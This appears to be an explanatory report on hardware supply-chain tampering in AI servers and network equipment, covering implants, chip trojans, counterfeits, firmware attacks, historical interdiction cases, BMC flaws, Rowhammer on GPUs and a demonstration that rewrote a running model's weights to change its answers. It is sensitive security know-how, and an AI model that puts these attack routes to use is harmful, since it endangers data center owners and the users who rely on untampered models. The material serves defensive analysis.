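# Hardware supply-chain tampering and implants in AI servers and network equipment

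## How an AI server is built and where it can be altered

Hardware supply-chain tampering means secretly altering, swapping or faking computer equipment before its owner starts to use it. The standard catalog entry for it is in ATT&CK, a public list of attack techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) lists the technique as T1195.003. It covers any manipulation of hardware before it reaches the final customer, if the aim is to compromise data or a system. It also covers changes to firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. MITRE lists servers and network equipment among the targets.

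AI servers are hard to secure against tampering because so many people handle them. NVIDIA (2026), the leading designer of AI chips, said in a press release that more than 350 factories in 30 countries were working on its Vera Rubin generation of machines, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone.

### The parts

The GPU, a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, does the AI work. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes each module of NVIDIA's new machine. One rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) and 36 switch chips that connect the GPUs to one another. The GPUs sit in flat drawers called trays, four to a tray. Each pair of GPUs in a tray shares a circuit board with one CPU. A circuit board is a stiff laminated sheet with copper tracks inside that carry power and signals between the parts on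 its surface. Another board, the midplane, stands upright across the middle of the tray and joins the GPU boards to the modules at the front.

Those front modules include eight network cards, which send and receive the tray's data. Where the data leaves by optical fiber, it passes through an optical transceiver, a small plug that turns electrical signals into light and back. The fiber leads to a switch, a box with many ports that forwards traffic to the right machine. NVIDIA has started to build the optics into some of its switches, which eliminates most of the plugs, but Chu and colleagues expect the plug-in version of its newest Ethernet switch to be more common.

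Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that operators use to manage the server remotely. It works even when the main processors are off, and it can typically restart them or replace their firmware. Firmware is stored in flash memory, a kind of chip that keeps its contents without power. A tray has several such chips because the BMC, the network cards and other devices each need their own firmware. In NVIDIA's reference design, one BMC, a chip from Aspeed, sits on the BlueField-4 module. This module is itself a small computer that handles the tray's outside network traffic and can also control all eight network cards.

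A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has broad control over the machine and can sit on a replaceable module. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, treats a compromise of BMCs or other management equipment as especially damaging because it can spread across a whole cluster.

Each Vera Rubin rack has four shelves of six power supplies, which convert alternating current from the building into 50-volt direct current for the trays. The power supplies don't handle the owner's data, but anyone who controls enough of them can shut down the rack.

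### From the design to the data center floor

No industry standard divides this chain into stages, as the Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at a workshop that Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) wrote up for the US standards agency NIST in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*. Areno offered his own list for chips: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, test, provisioning and deployment. He also reported that Intel's teams had each modeled threats differently, which made it slow for them to compare their work. His list ends when the product goes into use, but Rekhi and colleagues also count maintenance and disposal, which matter for tampering too.

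A chip begins as code that engineers write in a specialized language to describe the circuit. Software turns this code into a physical layout, and the designers add ready-made blocks licensed from other companies. The designer's own staff, the block vendors and the makers of the design software could all change the circuit at this stage, and the change would appear in every chip made from that design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) is motivated by the problem that weaknesses introduced before fabrication can stay hidden until the chip is in service.

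The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA owns no foundry, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as examples of those it uses. Foundry staff hold the complete layout and could edit it before production. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that a dishonest foundry or block vendor alters the circuit and that the designer tests the finished chips without noticing. An attacker with this access must still find a useful place for the change, and the Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors.

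Next, a packaging plant joins the GPU's parts into one unit. A Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon, some smaller ones for input and output, and eight stacks of fast memory, which comes from separate manufacturers. Someone at the plant could in principle add or substitute a piece of silicon, and the finished package would cover it.

Meanwhile, another factory makes the bare circuit boards. The board for the rack's switch chips has 32 layers. Anyone who can edit the drawings or works on the production line could add or reroute a track between layers, where nobody can see it once the layers are bonded.

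During board assembly, machines solder the chips and many small supporting parts into place. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn as the main companies that do this for NVIDIA. An attacker could add an extra component at this stage or replace a genuine one, and the factory may also write the first firmware into flash memory. NVIDIA does not buy many of the parts itself. According to the *Business* chapter of the same annual report, it may buy memory, substrates and various components directly, while its suppliers procure most of the raw materials. For AMD's competing Helios rack, Chu and colleagues note that the assemblers even buy part of the main memory. A part's provenance, the record of who made, handled and changed it, can therefore start with a purchasing department that the final owner has never dealt with.

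For Vera Rubin, the board assembler also attaches the cold plate, a liquid-cooled metal cover that spans the whole GPU board. Earlier designs got their cold plates one step later, during tray assembly. Companies downstream therefore now cannot see the board without removing the cold plate.

Those companies slot the finished modules into trays. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for this; smaller manufacturers buy trays from them or assemble their own by hand. NVIDIA has removed the cables from inside the tray, and its chief executive said assembly now takes five minutes, down from two hours. The cable-free design is good for yield, and it presumably also shortens the time someone would need to swap a module, whether for repair or sabotage.

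Customers can substitute their own designs for the power delivery, BlueField-4 and management modules. Most of the largest cloud companies are likely to do so for BlueField-4, and they usually design their own management modules too. The parts with the most control over a server therefore differ between buyers and come through different suppliers. An inspector who checks hardware against a golden reference (a unit or design file trusted to be clean) needs a separate reference for each customer's version.

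Other manufacturers then mount the trays, switches and power shelves in a rack. EconoTimes reported in *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) that ASUS, which sells complete racks, planned to ship more of them in the last quarter of the year.

Shipping gives carriers, warehouse staff and customs officers access to the product. A GPU may also change owners more than once before it reaches a data center, because NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, integrators and distributors. At this stage someone can carry out an interdiction, which means intercepting a shipment, altering the goods and sending them on to the buyer. Some shipments also stop for official inspection. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to ship small amounts of its older H200 GPU to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United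 States. Nothing suggests that the inspectors alter the chips, but a Chinese buyer has to trust that they don't.

Outsiders still have access to servers after delivery. Supermicro, a large server maker, offers a team that stays with a project from the first site survey through commissioning and later support. Repair technicians open machines that have already passed inspection, and the spare parts they bring may come from a different source than the originals. When the owner sells the equipment, any alterations made to it pass to the next buyer. Some of it ends up on the gray market, where genuine or supposedly genuine goods are sold outside the maker's authorized channels.

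### Four kinds of tampering

People use "tampered hardware" for at least four different things, and a check that catches one may be useless against the others.

A hardware implant is a part that has been added to a device, or altered, so that it secretly serves someone other than the owner. It might sit on a circuit board, in a cable or inside a power supply. One form is the interposer, a small board or chip placed in a connection to read or change the signals passing through it. Because an implant is a separate object, or at least a visible change to one, someone who carefully compares the device with a clean unit has some chance of finding it.

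A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuit inside a chip, made during design, fabrication or packaging. A board with an altered chip can still match its drawings exactly, with every part in the right place and from the right manufacturer.

Counterfeit parts are sold as something they are not. They include copies, used chips sold as new, and lower-grade parts labeled as a better grade (remarked parts). People usually sell them for money, and a counterfeit may work for years or fail early without anyone having intended to spy on the buyer. It is still evidence that the supply chain may be vulnerable, because a channel that lets a fake through could also let an implant through.

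Altering firmware changes the contents of a device's flash memory but not its hardware. Hackers can do this remotely to a running server, which is an ordinary computer security problem. It becomes a supply-chain problem when someone alters the firmware before delivery, or when an implant alters it afterwards. Hardware implants and altered firmware can overlap, since an implant may do nothing except rewrite a little firmware as the machine starts.

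MITRE covers altered hardware and altered firmware in one entry. The only mitigation it lists is to verify the integrity of the startup firmware with the help of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records what a machine loads as it starts. This check can expose changed firmware but would miss an added part that leaves the firmware unchanged. For that case, MITRE recommends physical inspection.

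### What an attacker could want

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which make up most of its value. A cluster also holds training data, customers' queries and the encryption keys that protect both. Other attackers may prefer to corrupt the results or switch the machines off. These aims require very different implants or trojans, mainly because only theft requires getting data out of the building.

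An attacker copying a model's weights needs a high-capacity route out of the server. A model with one trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up four trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. One of the rack's 800-gigabit-per-second network ports could send that in five seconds if nobody were monitoring it. A hidden channel would need about 46 days at one megabit per second, and more than 120 years at one kilobit per second. Other data an attacker might want to read varies much more in size. Bulk training data is as hard to move as weights, but an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so a very slow channel is enough. Data can also leave without a network, on a drive or module sent out for repair or resale.

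Stealing a model may be the easier part for an attacker who can reach the hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers with physical access to a GPU extracted an entire neural network from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. NVIDIA advertises encryption across the high-speed links in Vera Rubin, which is meant to prevent this kind of eavesdropping.

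An attacker who wants to corrupt results doesn't need a way to get data out of the system. The trojan in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* makes the chip's multiplying circuits wear out early, so the chip passes the factory's tests and later begins to make errors. Smith and Ingram, who work at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, add subtler goals: slowing a system down, flooding its users with false alarms, or lowering a model's accuracy. Without a return signal, though, it is hard for the attacker to know whether the sabotage worked or whether the owner replaced the faulty unit.

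Similarly, an attacker who wants to switch machines off needs a trigger, which could be a timer inside the part or a signal from outside, but doesn't need to get any data back. The attacker might even use a legitimate feature to do this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that would let an authorized party disable AI chips. One of its security goals is that nobody should be able to use those circuits to block rightful users' chips, leak their data or manipulate their computations.

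Strict control of outgoing traffic therefore helps prevent theft but does almost nothing to stop sabotage. How much an owner should worry about tampering depends on who might attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data center that rival states would all have to trust. It concludes that hidden hardware changes, though not necessarily a concern in most security situations, matter a great deal there because the most capable states would have reason to attempt them.

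Specialists disagree about how serious the threat is and where to place trust. Some argue that states already tamper with equipment, so owners must assume that AI servers are targets. Others reply that attackers usually have better options than adding hardware, or that fraud is the more common danger. Trust could rest on the country and company of origin, on devices that prove what they are, or on data centers built to withstand a tampered part. These views differ on six questions: whether the Supermicro implants reported in the news in 2018 existed, how much a small implant on a circuit board can do, whether anyone can find a malicious change inside a chip, whether inspectors can find tampering in dense GPU servers and switches, whether attestation (a device's signed statement about its identity and firmware) reveals altered hardware, and whether banning vendors or moving assembly lowers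 the risk.

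## The view that states already tamper with equipment, so AI servers must be presumed targets

The argument for presuming that AI servers are targets is based on precedent. Intelligence agencies have altered equipment on its way to buyers for at least fifty years, and the documented cases involve ordinary commercial products such as typewriters, servers, routers and pagers. On this view, an agency that tampered with equipment to get diplomats' letters or a telephone company's records would do the same to get the weights of a leading AI model, and the owner probably wouldn't notice.

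### The typewriters in Moscow

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), by a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), is the fullest public account of such an operation, the Soviet bugging of IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad. In August 1983 the NSA learned that a US ally had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy's equipment. Until then, American officials had believed that the Soviets only bugged rooms, with microphones. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that if the Soviets would go to these lengths against an ally, the United States should expect to be a high-priority target too. They were correct, and people who presume that AI servers are targets make the same inference.

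President Reagan approved a search, named GUNMAN, in February 1984. The NSA shipped about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow and brought eleven tons back to its headquarters in Maryland, where about 25 people examined every item by eye and then by X-ray. They compared each X-ray with a golden reference, an image of a clean unit. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that ran its length. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, because some Selectrics had a memory that could account for extra circuits, but the odd location persuaded them that it was. Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment contained bugs, and later searches uncovered seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

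A Selectric prints with a ball that carries all the characters. Each keystroke moves a set of metal arms, and the combination of movements determines how the ball turns and tilts. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with nonmagnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets' movements, and circuits converted each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight characters, the bug sent all 32 bits by radio to a nearby listening post. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters must have shared one, and the bug could not register spaces or hyphens. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets could probably still recover the text using probability.

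This is a tiny amount of data by the standards of an AI server, but it was enough because the attacker wanted text. Many of the searchers had expected to find something in the embassy's cipher machines, but the bug read the text before it was encrypted. An attacker who tapped unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU would likewise not need to break any encryption.

The earliest bugged typewriter went to Moscow in October 1976 and the last ones in January 1984, and the bug went through five versions in that time. In 1978 an American technician examined typewriters at the embassy, but he assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's own power, so he X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power circuit. Battery-powered bugs left those parts unchanged. Inspectors who searched for radio signals also missed the bugs, because the transmissions were very short and used the same band as Soviet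 television stations, and the Soviets could switch the bugs off remotely when an inspection team was around.

Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs officials had the typewriters, which makes this an interdiction. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. The FBI later tried to find out when each bugged typewriter had arrived and who had used it, but failed, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. Without that information, nobody could determine what the Soviets had read.

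GUNMAN is good evidence that X-ray comparison can find a well-hidden implant, but it also shows how much work this takes. The team used 10,000 sheets of a Polaroid film, and the manufacturer made only about 3,000 sheets of it a year. The technician who found the first bug told Maneki that he was lucky and could easily have missed it after so many hours of looking at X-rays. The embassy's original diagrams often didn't match the equipment that suppliers had delivered, which is a problem for anyone who uses design files as a reference.

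The NSA also had to keep the Soviets from altering the replacements. Before shipping, its staff X-rayed and took apart each item so they would have a record to compare it with later. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, closed the burlap wrapping with staples that had microscopic marks, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the doors. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the shipment.

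### The NSA's own interdictions

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by an NSA manager in a classified internal newsletter that later leaked, describes how the agency tampered with equipment during delivery. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the collection of communications and other electronic signals.) American agencies intercept a shipment of servers, routers or similar devices bound for a target and redirect it to a secret location. There, staff of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, carefully open the packages and install beacon implants in the devices at a "load station". They then repackage the devices and send them on to the buyer.

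A beacon is an implant that contacts its operator to report that it is running. Because it does this from inside the target's network, the operator doesn't need to break in from outside. The newsletter doesn't specify whether the beacons were added parts or altered firmware. Computerworld's *NSA intercepts computer deliveries to plant spyware*, summarizing reporting by the German magazine Der Spiegel, describes load stations as workshops that install either malware or hardware components. The newsletter is therefore strong evidence of interdiction, but it doesn't prove the use of hardware implants in particular.

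In one example from the newsletter, the NSA altered devices that it knew were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for use in the country's internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon called back. The operators used it to explore the network and discovered that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. They could then automatically copy call records that showed who had called whom and from where. The access also led them to other mobile networks in the region and to the content of calls.

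The beacon was silent for months, perhaps because the Syrians had left the equipment in storage or because it was set to wait. In either case, a buyer who monitored a new server's traffic for only a day or two after delivery would have missed it. The example also shows that a state may not know in advance what it will gain from an implant. An agency could alter a few switches bound for an AI company without any specific plan to steal a model, just to have a way in later.

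The author was boasting to colleagues and may have exaggerated in calling these operations some of the most productive in the unit. But the boasting is hardly a reason to doubt that the operations took place, since the author had no outside audience to deceive.

### The 2013 catalog

In December 2013 Der Spiegel published nearly 50 pages of the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), a catalog from which the agency's staff could order spying tools. The pages date from 2008 and 2009. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but the pages are probably genuine, because in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released working hacking tools whose names matched some entries in the catalog.

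Most of the catalog's entries for servers and network equipment alter firmware, and the NSA could install several of them over the internet. News coverage often treated the whole catalog as a list of hardware implants. The table sorts the main entries.

| Entry | Target | What the NSA alters or adds | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Startup firmware | Remote, or interdiction with a USB drive |
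| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Firmware | Remote, if another NSA implant is already there |
| SOUFFLETROUGH | Juniper SSG firewalls | Startup firmware | Remote, if another NSA implant is already there |
| HALLUXWATER | Huawei Eudemon firewalls | Startup firmware | A firmware upgrade |
| HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Startup firmware | Remote |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant server | Startup firmware and an added part with a radio | Interdiction |
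| GODSURGE | Dell PowerEdge servers | An added part on a debugging port | Physical |
| FIREWALK | Ethernet networks | A replacement network socket with a radio | Physical |

The firmware entries give the NSA persistence, meaning its access survives when the owner cleans the machine. Three more entries, for Juniper routers, were designed to survive even the physical replacement of the router's memory card, though the NSA described only one of these as finished. According to the DEITYBOUNCE sheet, a "non-technical operator" with a USB drive could install that firmware implant during an interdiction.

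For IRONCHEF, the NSA intercepted an HP server and installed a spying program, an altered version of the startup firmware, and a small piece of hardware that could send and receive by radio. If the owner removed the program, the NSA could use the radio link to find out why and then reinstall it. Monitoring the server's network connection would not reveal this link. FIREWALK looks like an ordinary network socket, but it can copy traffic, insert its own, and relay data by radio, so it can get around a firewall or reach a network with no internet connection. The NSA listed 50 FIREWALK units at $537,000, or nearly $11,000 each, and had only a prototype in August 2008.

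GODSURGE is the entry closest to the common idea of a hardware implant in a server. The Register's *How the NSA hacks PCs, phones, routers, hard disks* (2013) describes it as hardware that attaches to a JTAG port, a connector that engineers use to test and debug a board. The port can give an attacker full access to the machine because it lets engineers control the processor directly. The implant uses off-the-shelf components that investigators could not trace to the NSA.

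*Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) found no sign in the documents that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or known about the tools. Juniper told Dark Reading (2013) that it was not aware of such firmware implants in its products, and Cisco and Dell denied working with any government to weaken theirs. If these denials are true, which seems likely, a buyer can't rule out tampering by choosing an honest manufacturer.

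The sheets cover servers that left the market long ago, so they are weak evidence about what would work against a current AI server. They are better evidence of intent, because they show that the NSA had a standing product line for altering servers and routers, with prices and delivery times.

### Cisco's response

The newsletter became public on May 13, 2014, in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*. The newsletter mentions servers and routers without naming a manufacturer, but the book alleged that the NSA had tampered with Cisco's products. Cisco concluded in its *Customer Recommendations*, published three days later, that the material contained no information about specific Cisco products, no details of interdiction or implant techniques, and no new security vulnerabilities.

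These conclusions are narrow. Interdiction doesn't require a vulnerability in the usual sense, because the attacker has physical access to the device, and Cisco could not show that no one had altered its shipments. It mostly advised customers to secure their networks and monitor them for unexpected traffic. Monitoring can detect an implant that communicates over the customer's network, but not one that uses its own radio.

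Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, also wrote to President Obama that month, asking for rules of conduct for US surveillance and warning that such operations would undermine trust in American technology companies. In 2015 the company's security chief, John Stewart, said Cisco would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them, so that an interceptor could not tell which box to open. He did not claim that this would stop a determined agency. Some customers collected their hardware in person.

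Decoy addresses would be hard to use for an AI data center. A few routers can be shipped to an empty office, but almost everyone who handles a large order of 72-GPU racks, some with modules specific to one cloud company, can tell who the buyer is. Collecting the racks or sending an escort would be more practical, but would protect only the last part of the journey.

### Exploding pagers in Lebanon

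On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged that he had approved the operation. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, had made them under license. Intelligence officers told The New York Times that BAC was an Israeli front. As the supplier, Israel could build explosives into the pagers from the start and didn't need to intercept shipments. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners after delivery and noticed nothing suspicious. The operation is the clearest public evidence that a state can run a supplier and tamper with thousands of identical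 devices. A buyer can't detect this kind of tampering by comparing units from the same delivery, because none of them is clean.

### Trackers in AI server shipments

The public case closest to AI hardware involves the US government, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert there. The Citizen published a long version of the story as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips.

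Most of these trackers were in the packaging. But in one 2024 case, two people described a shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

A tracker inside a server is a hardware implant, but it can't necessarily read the server's data. Nothing in the report suggests that the trackers were connected to the servers' circuits, and a device that only reports its position doesn't need to be. But someone opened AI servers between the factory and the buyer, put trackers inside, and sent the servers on, and the same access could be used to install an implant for espionage.

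The evidence for the trackers comes mostly from anonymous sources. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Supermicro declined to discuss its security practices. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) includes a statement from NVIDIA denying that it installs secret trackers in its products. None of these statements contradicts the report. US agents don't always tell a company about a tracker, and they may have a judge's warrant or only administrative approval. The practice dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

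Smugglers believed the trackers were real. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely inspected diverted servers for them. In a US criminal case from the same month, an affidavit quotes a message telling one of the defendants to check carefully for a tracker on servers made by Quanta. The resellers had evidently found some trackers by inspecting servers, but they were looking for a separate object with a battery and an antenna. A part disguised as a normal component would be much harder to recognize.

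The motive for tracking shipments remains. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to trace routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably still reach China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Much of the later policy discussion has moved to open methods. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses location verification, which would help regulators determine where a chip is. This has become a leading proposal for enforcing the export rules. Chinese officials distrust this approach as well. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over fears that its chips contained back doors, which NVIDIA denied.

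Criminals, as well as spies, reach this equipment in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in which thieves took over accounts and faked GPS signals. If criminals can take whole shipments, an intelligence agency can presumably divert one overnight and return it.

### How far the record goes

The known cases show that states alter selected shipments to buyers they care about. The Soviet Union and the United States both altered equipment in transit, and Israel did so as the supplier. In the Soviet and American espionage cases, the attacker knew where the equipment was going. The NSA's hacking unit carried out about 279 operations of all kinds in 2010, according to Dark Reading, and many would have needed no access to a shipment. The Register noted that the NSA needed help from the FBI and CIA to install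 its hardware, which suggests selective use. Israel altered thousands of pagers, but they were for a single customer.

None of these cases shows a state altering a manufacturer's general production and so sending tampered machines to buyers worldwide. The best-known allegation of factory tampering, the 2018 reports about Supermicro, remains disputed. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because the public learns about these operations by accident. The typewriter bugs lasted eight years and were found after a tip from an ally, and a leak revealed the NSA's interdictions. Tampering with a whole production run would be riskier for the attacker, though, because it would put thousands of samples in the hands of strangers, any of whom might take one apart.

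The strength of the presumption should therefore depend on the buyer. A company that trains leading models, or a government that runs them on secret data, resembles the embassy in Moscow because a state has an obvious reason to single it out and its orders are easy to recognize. Such a buyer can reasonably assume that someone will try to tamper with its equipment, an assumption built into the highest security levels proposed for AI labs. A small firm that buys a few servers from a distributor's stock is a less likely target, since an interceptor would have to want its data in particular and know which servers it was going to get.

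## The view that added hardware is rarely an attacker's best choice

Many security specialists accept that hardware implants are possible but expect an attacker who compares the options to choose something else. Even a state targeting a particular AI company may never tamper with its servers. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2018) doubted Bloomberg's report that China had put malicious chips on Supermicro's server boards. He argued that a photograph of the chip would have appeared by then if this had been done on a large scale, and that there were easier, more effective and less obvious ways to put a back door into networking equipment.

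Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security teacher quoted in Bloomberg's story, raised similar objections on the podcast *Risky Business* in October 2018. He had told the reporter that the approach would not scale and that an attacker could get the same result more easily through other hardware, firmware or software. His doubts are somewhat more credible because, as he pointed out, fear of hardware attacks is good for his business.

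### What an implant costs

An implant has to fit one particular board. It needs space, power and a connection to the right signals, and the manufacturer can change all of these by revising the layout. AI servers change much faster than the typewriters the Soviets bugged, and an attacker would have to keep up with those changes and with the modules that large cloud companies design for themselves. The attacker would also need a sample of each version to test the implant on, and the newest AI machines are expensive and hard to buy quietly.

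Someone has to install the implant, and anyone who helps might talk. Once the altered server ships, the attacker can't retrieve the implant, and it may end up in the wrong place. A distributor can reassign the server to another customer, and a board that fails early may go back to the manufacturer, whose engineers can compare it with the original drawings.

An added chip can expose the attacker for as long as it stays on the board. An investigator can photograph it, X-ray it and try to trace its components, whereas an intruder who used a stolen password can often delete the logs. One discovery can also end a whole operation, because the owner knows what to look for in every similar machine, as happened with the Moscow typewriters.

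This part of the argument is weaker when the tampered parts look genuine, because a photograph of the board would show nothing odd. One of Schneier's readers asked why an attacker would need to add a chip when it might be possible to change the circuit inside an existing one or the code in a programmable one.

### The cheaper ways in

Remote intrusion doesn't require the preparation that a hardware implant does. In an episode reported in September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Breaking into a company doesn't in itself give an attacker its model weights, but it is a first step.

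Bribing a system administrator can be even cheaper. The administrator already has working credentials and knows which machines matter, which an outsider with an implant would have to find out. The administrator might confess, but a corrupt employee's involvement alone reveals less about who is behind the attack than a custom chip on a server board, which suggests a well-funded laboratory. The employee could be working for a competitor or a criminal.

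An attacker who wants to work below the operating system can alter firmware, and the BMC is the obvious place to start. NVIDIA's security researchers logged in to a BMC and combined flaws in its firmware to download sensitive files, including one containing scrambled passwords. With full control of the BMC, they used its remote console to get a command line on the main machine without any user's password. Secure Boot, which checks the software loaded at startup, was turned off on that machine.

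Some flaws don't require a login. Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security, describes one in NVIDIA's DGX servers with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It could let a remote attacker put a lasting back door in the BMC's firmware and from there control all the software on the server, including the models and their training data. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* lists a related flaw in NVIDIA's newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that lets someone with administrator rights on the BMC take over another management controller.

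Attackers do target firmware. Headlines collected by Eclypsium report attacks on a maximum-severity flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used brand of BMC firmware, and the flaw's addition to the US government's list of flaws under active exploitation. Although the NSA could intercept shipments, most of the server and router tools in its catalog altered firmware.

Other attacks exploit a weakness in the hardware without altering it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes tests in which researchers flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that a later attack on the same GPU got past its error correction and gained full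 control of the host computer.

Rowhammer can also help an attacker steal model weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) tests an attacker whose program shares a GPU with the victim's. The researchers copied the weights of models from four families, about 16 gigabytes each, and could reliably tell from simple statistics which family a model came from. Sabotage by Rowhammer leaves little evidence. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) considers an attacker who flips a small number of bits to steer a deployed model's decisions and then stops, so no malicious process keeps running.

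These attacks usually require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine. The A6000 also uses a different kind of memory from the stacked memory in NVIDIA's data center GPUs, so the results may not carry over to them. Still, a rented account on a shared machine costs far less than a custom implant.

### Changing a running model from below

An October 2026 experiment by Eclypsium and NVIDIA is a good test of the skeptics' argument because it aimed to change a model's answers from beneath the operating system, a goal for which someone might want an implant. CNN's Sean Lyngaas (2026) covered it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* on October 29, the day Eclypsium published its report. Eclypsium's companion post, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), credits both companies as authors and describes the aim as showing how compromised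 infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's story, the attack works only if the attacker already controls either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a network module such as BlueField-4. Certain protective settings must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

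The researchers used this access to alter a model's weights remotely, and the model then gave higher odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In their other example, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack can take less than a minute, and users would not notice it, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

Altering the weights in memory works because operators normally verify a model before they load it. They can check that the file on disk matches the original, but the server computes its answers from a copy in memory. The report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap" between the model the operator verified and the one running. Reloading the clean file would presumably undo the change, unless the attacker still controlled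 the DPU or BMC and could repeat it.

The attack uses parts that the server already has, so it needs no added chip. As Geller (2026) summarizes it in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Eclypsium's report names the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as an easier target than the DPU. Ordinary software on the host can do similar damage. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory, though they work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect this. In August 2026, NVIDIA patched a flaw in its NemoClaw software that researchers had used to persistently poison a model's behavior, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

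The experiment is weaker evidence that such an attack is easy, because it begins after the attacker has taken over the DPU or BMC. An attacker could do that through a firmware flaw, but also with an implant that rewrites the BMC's firmware. NVIDIA's spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and said that strong memory-access protections block this path. Eclypsium replied that such controls work only as well as operators configure them. The experiment is compatible with both statements. Its practical importance depends on how many data centers leave the protections off.

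Both companies also have a commercial interest in the findings. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks GPUs, BMCs and switches for tampering, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's program for startups ten months before the report. NVIDIA was promoting a new security platform. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The basic result is unsurprising, because anyone who can write to a server's memory can change a model stored there. The commercial interest gives more reason for caution about how often this is likely to happen than about whether it is possible.

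### What added hardware can still do

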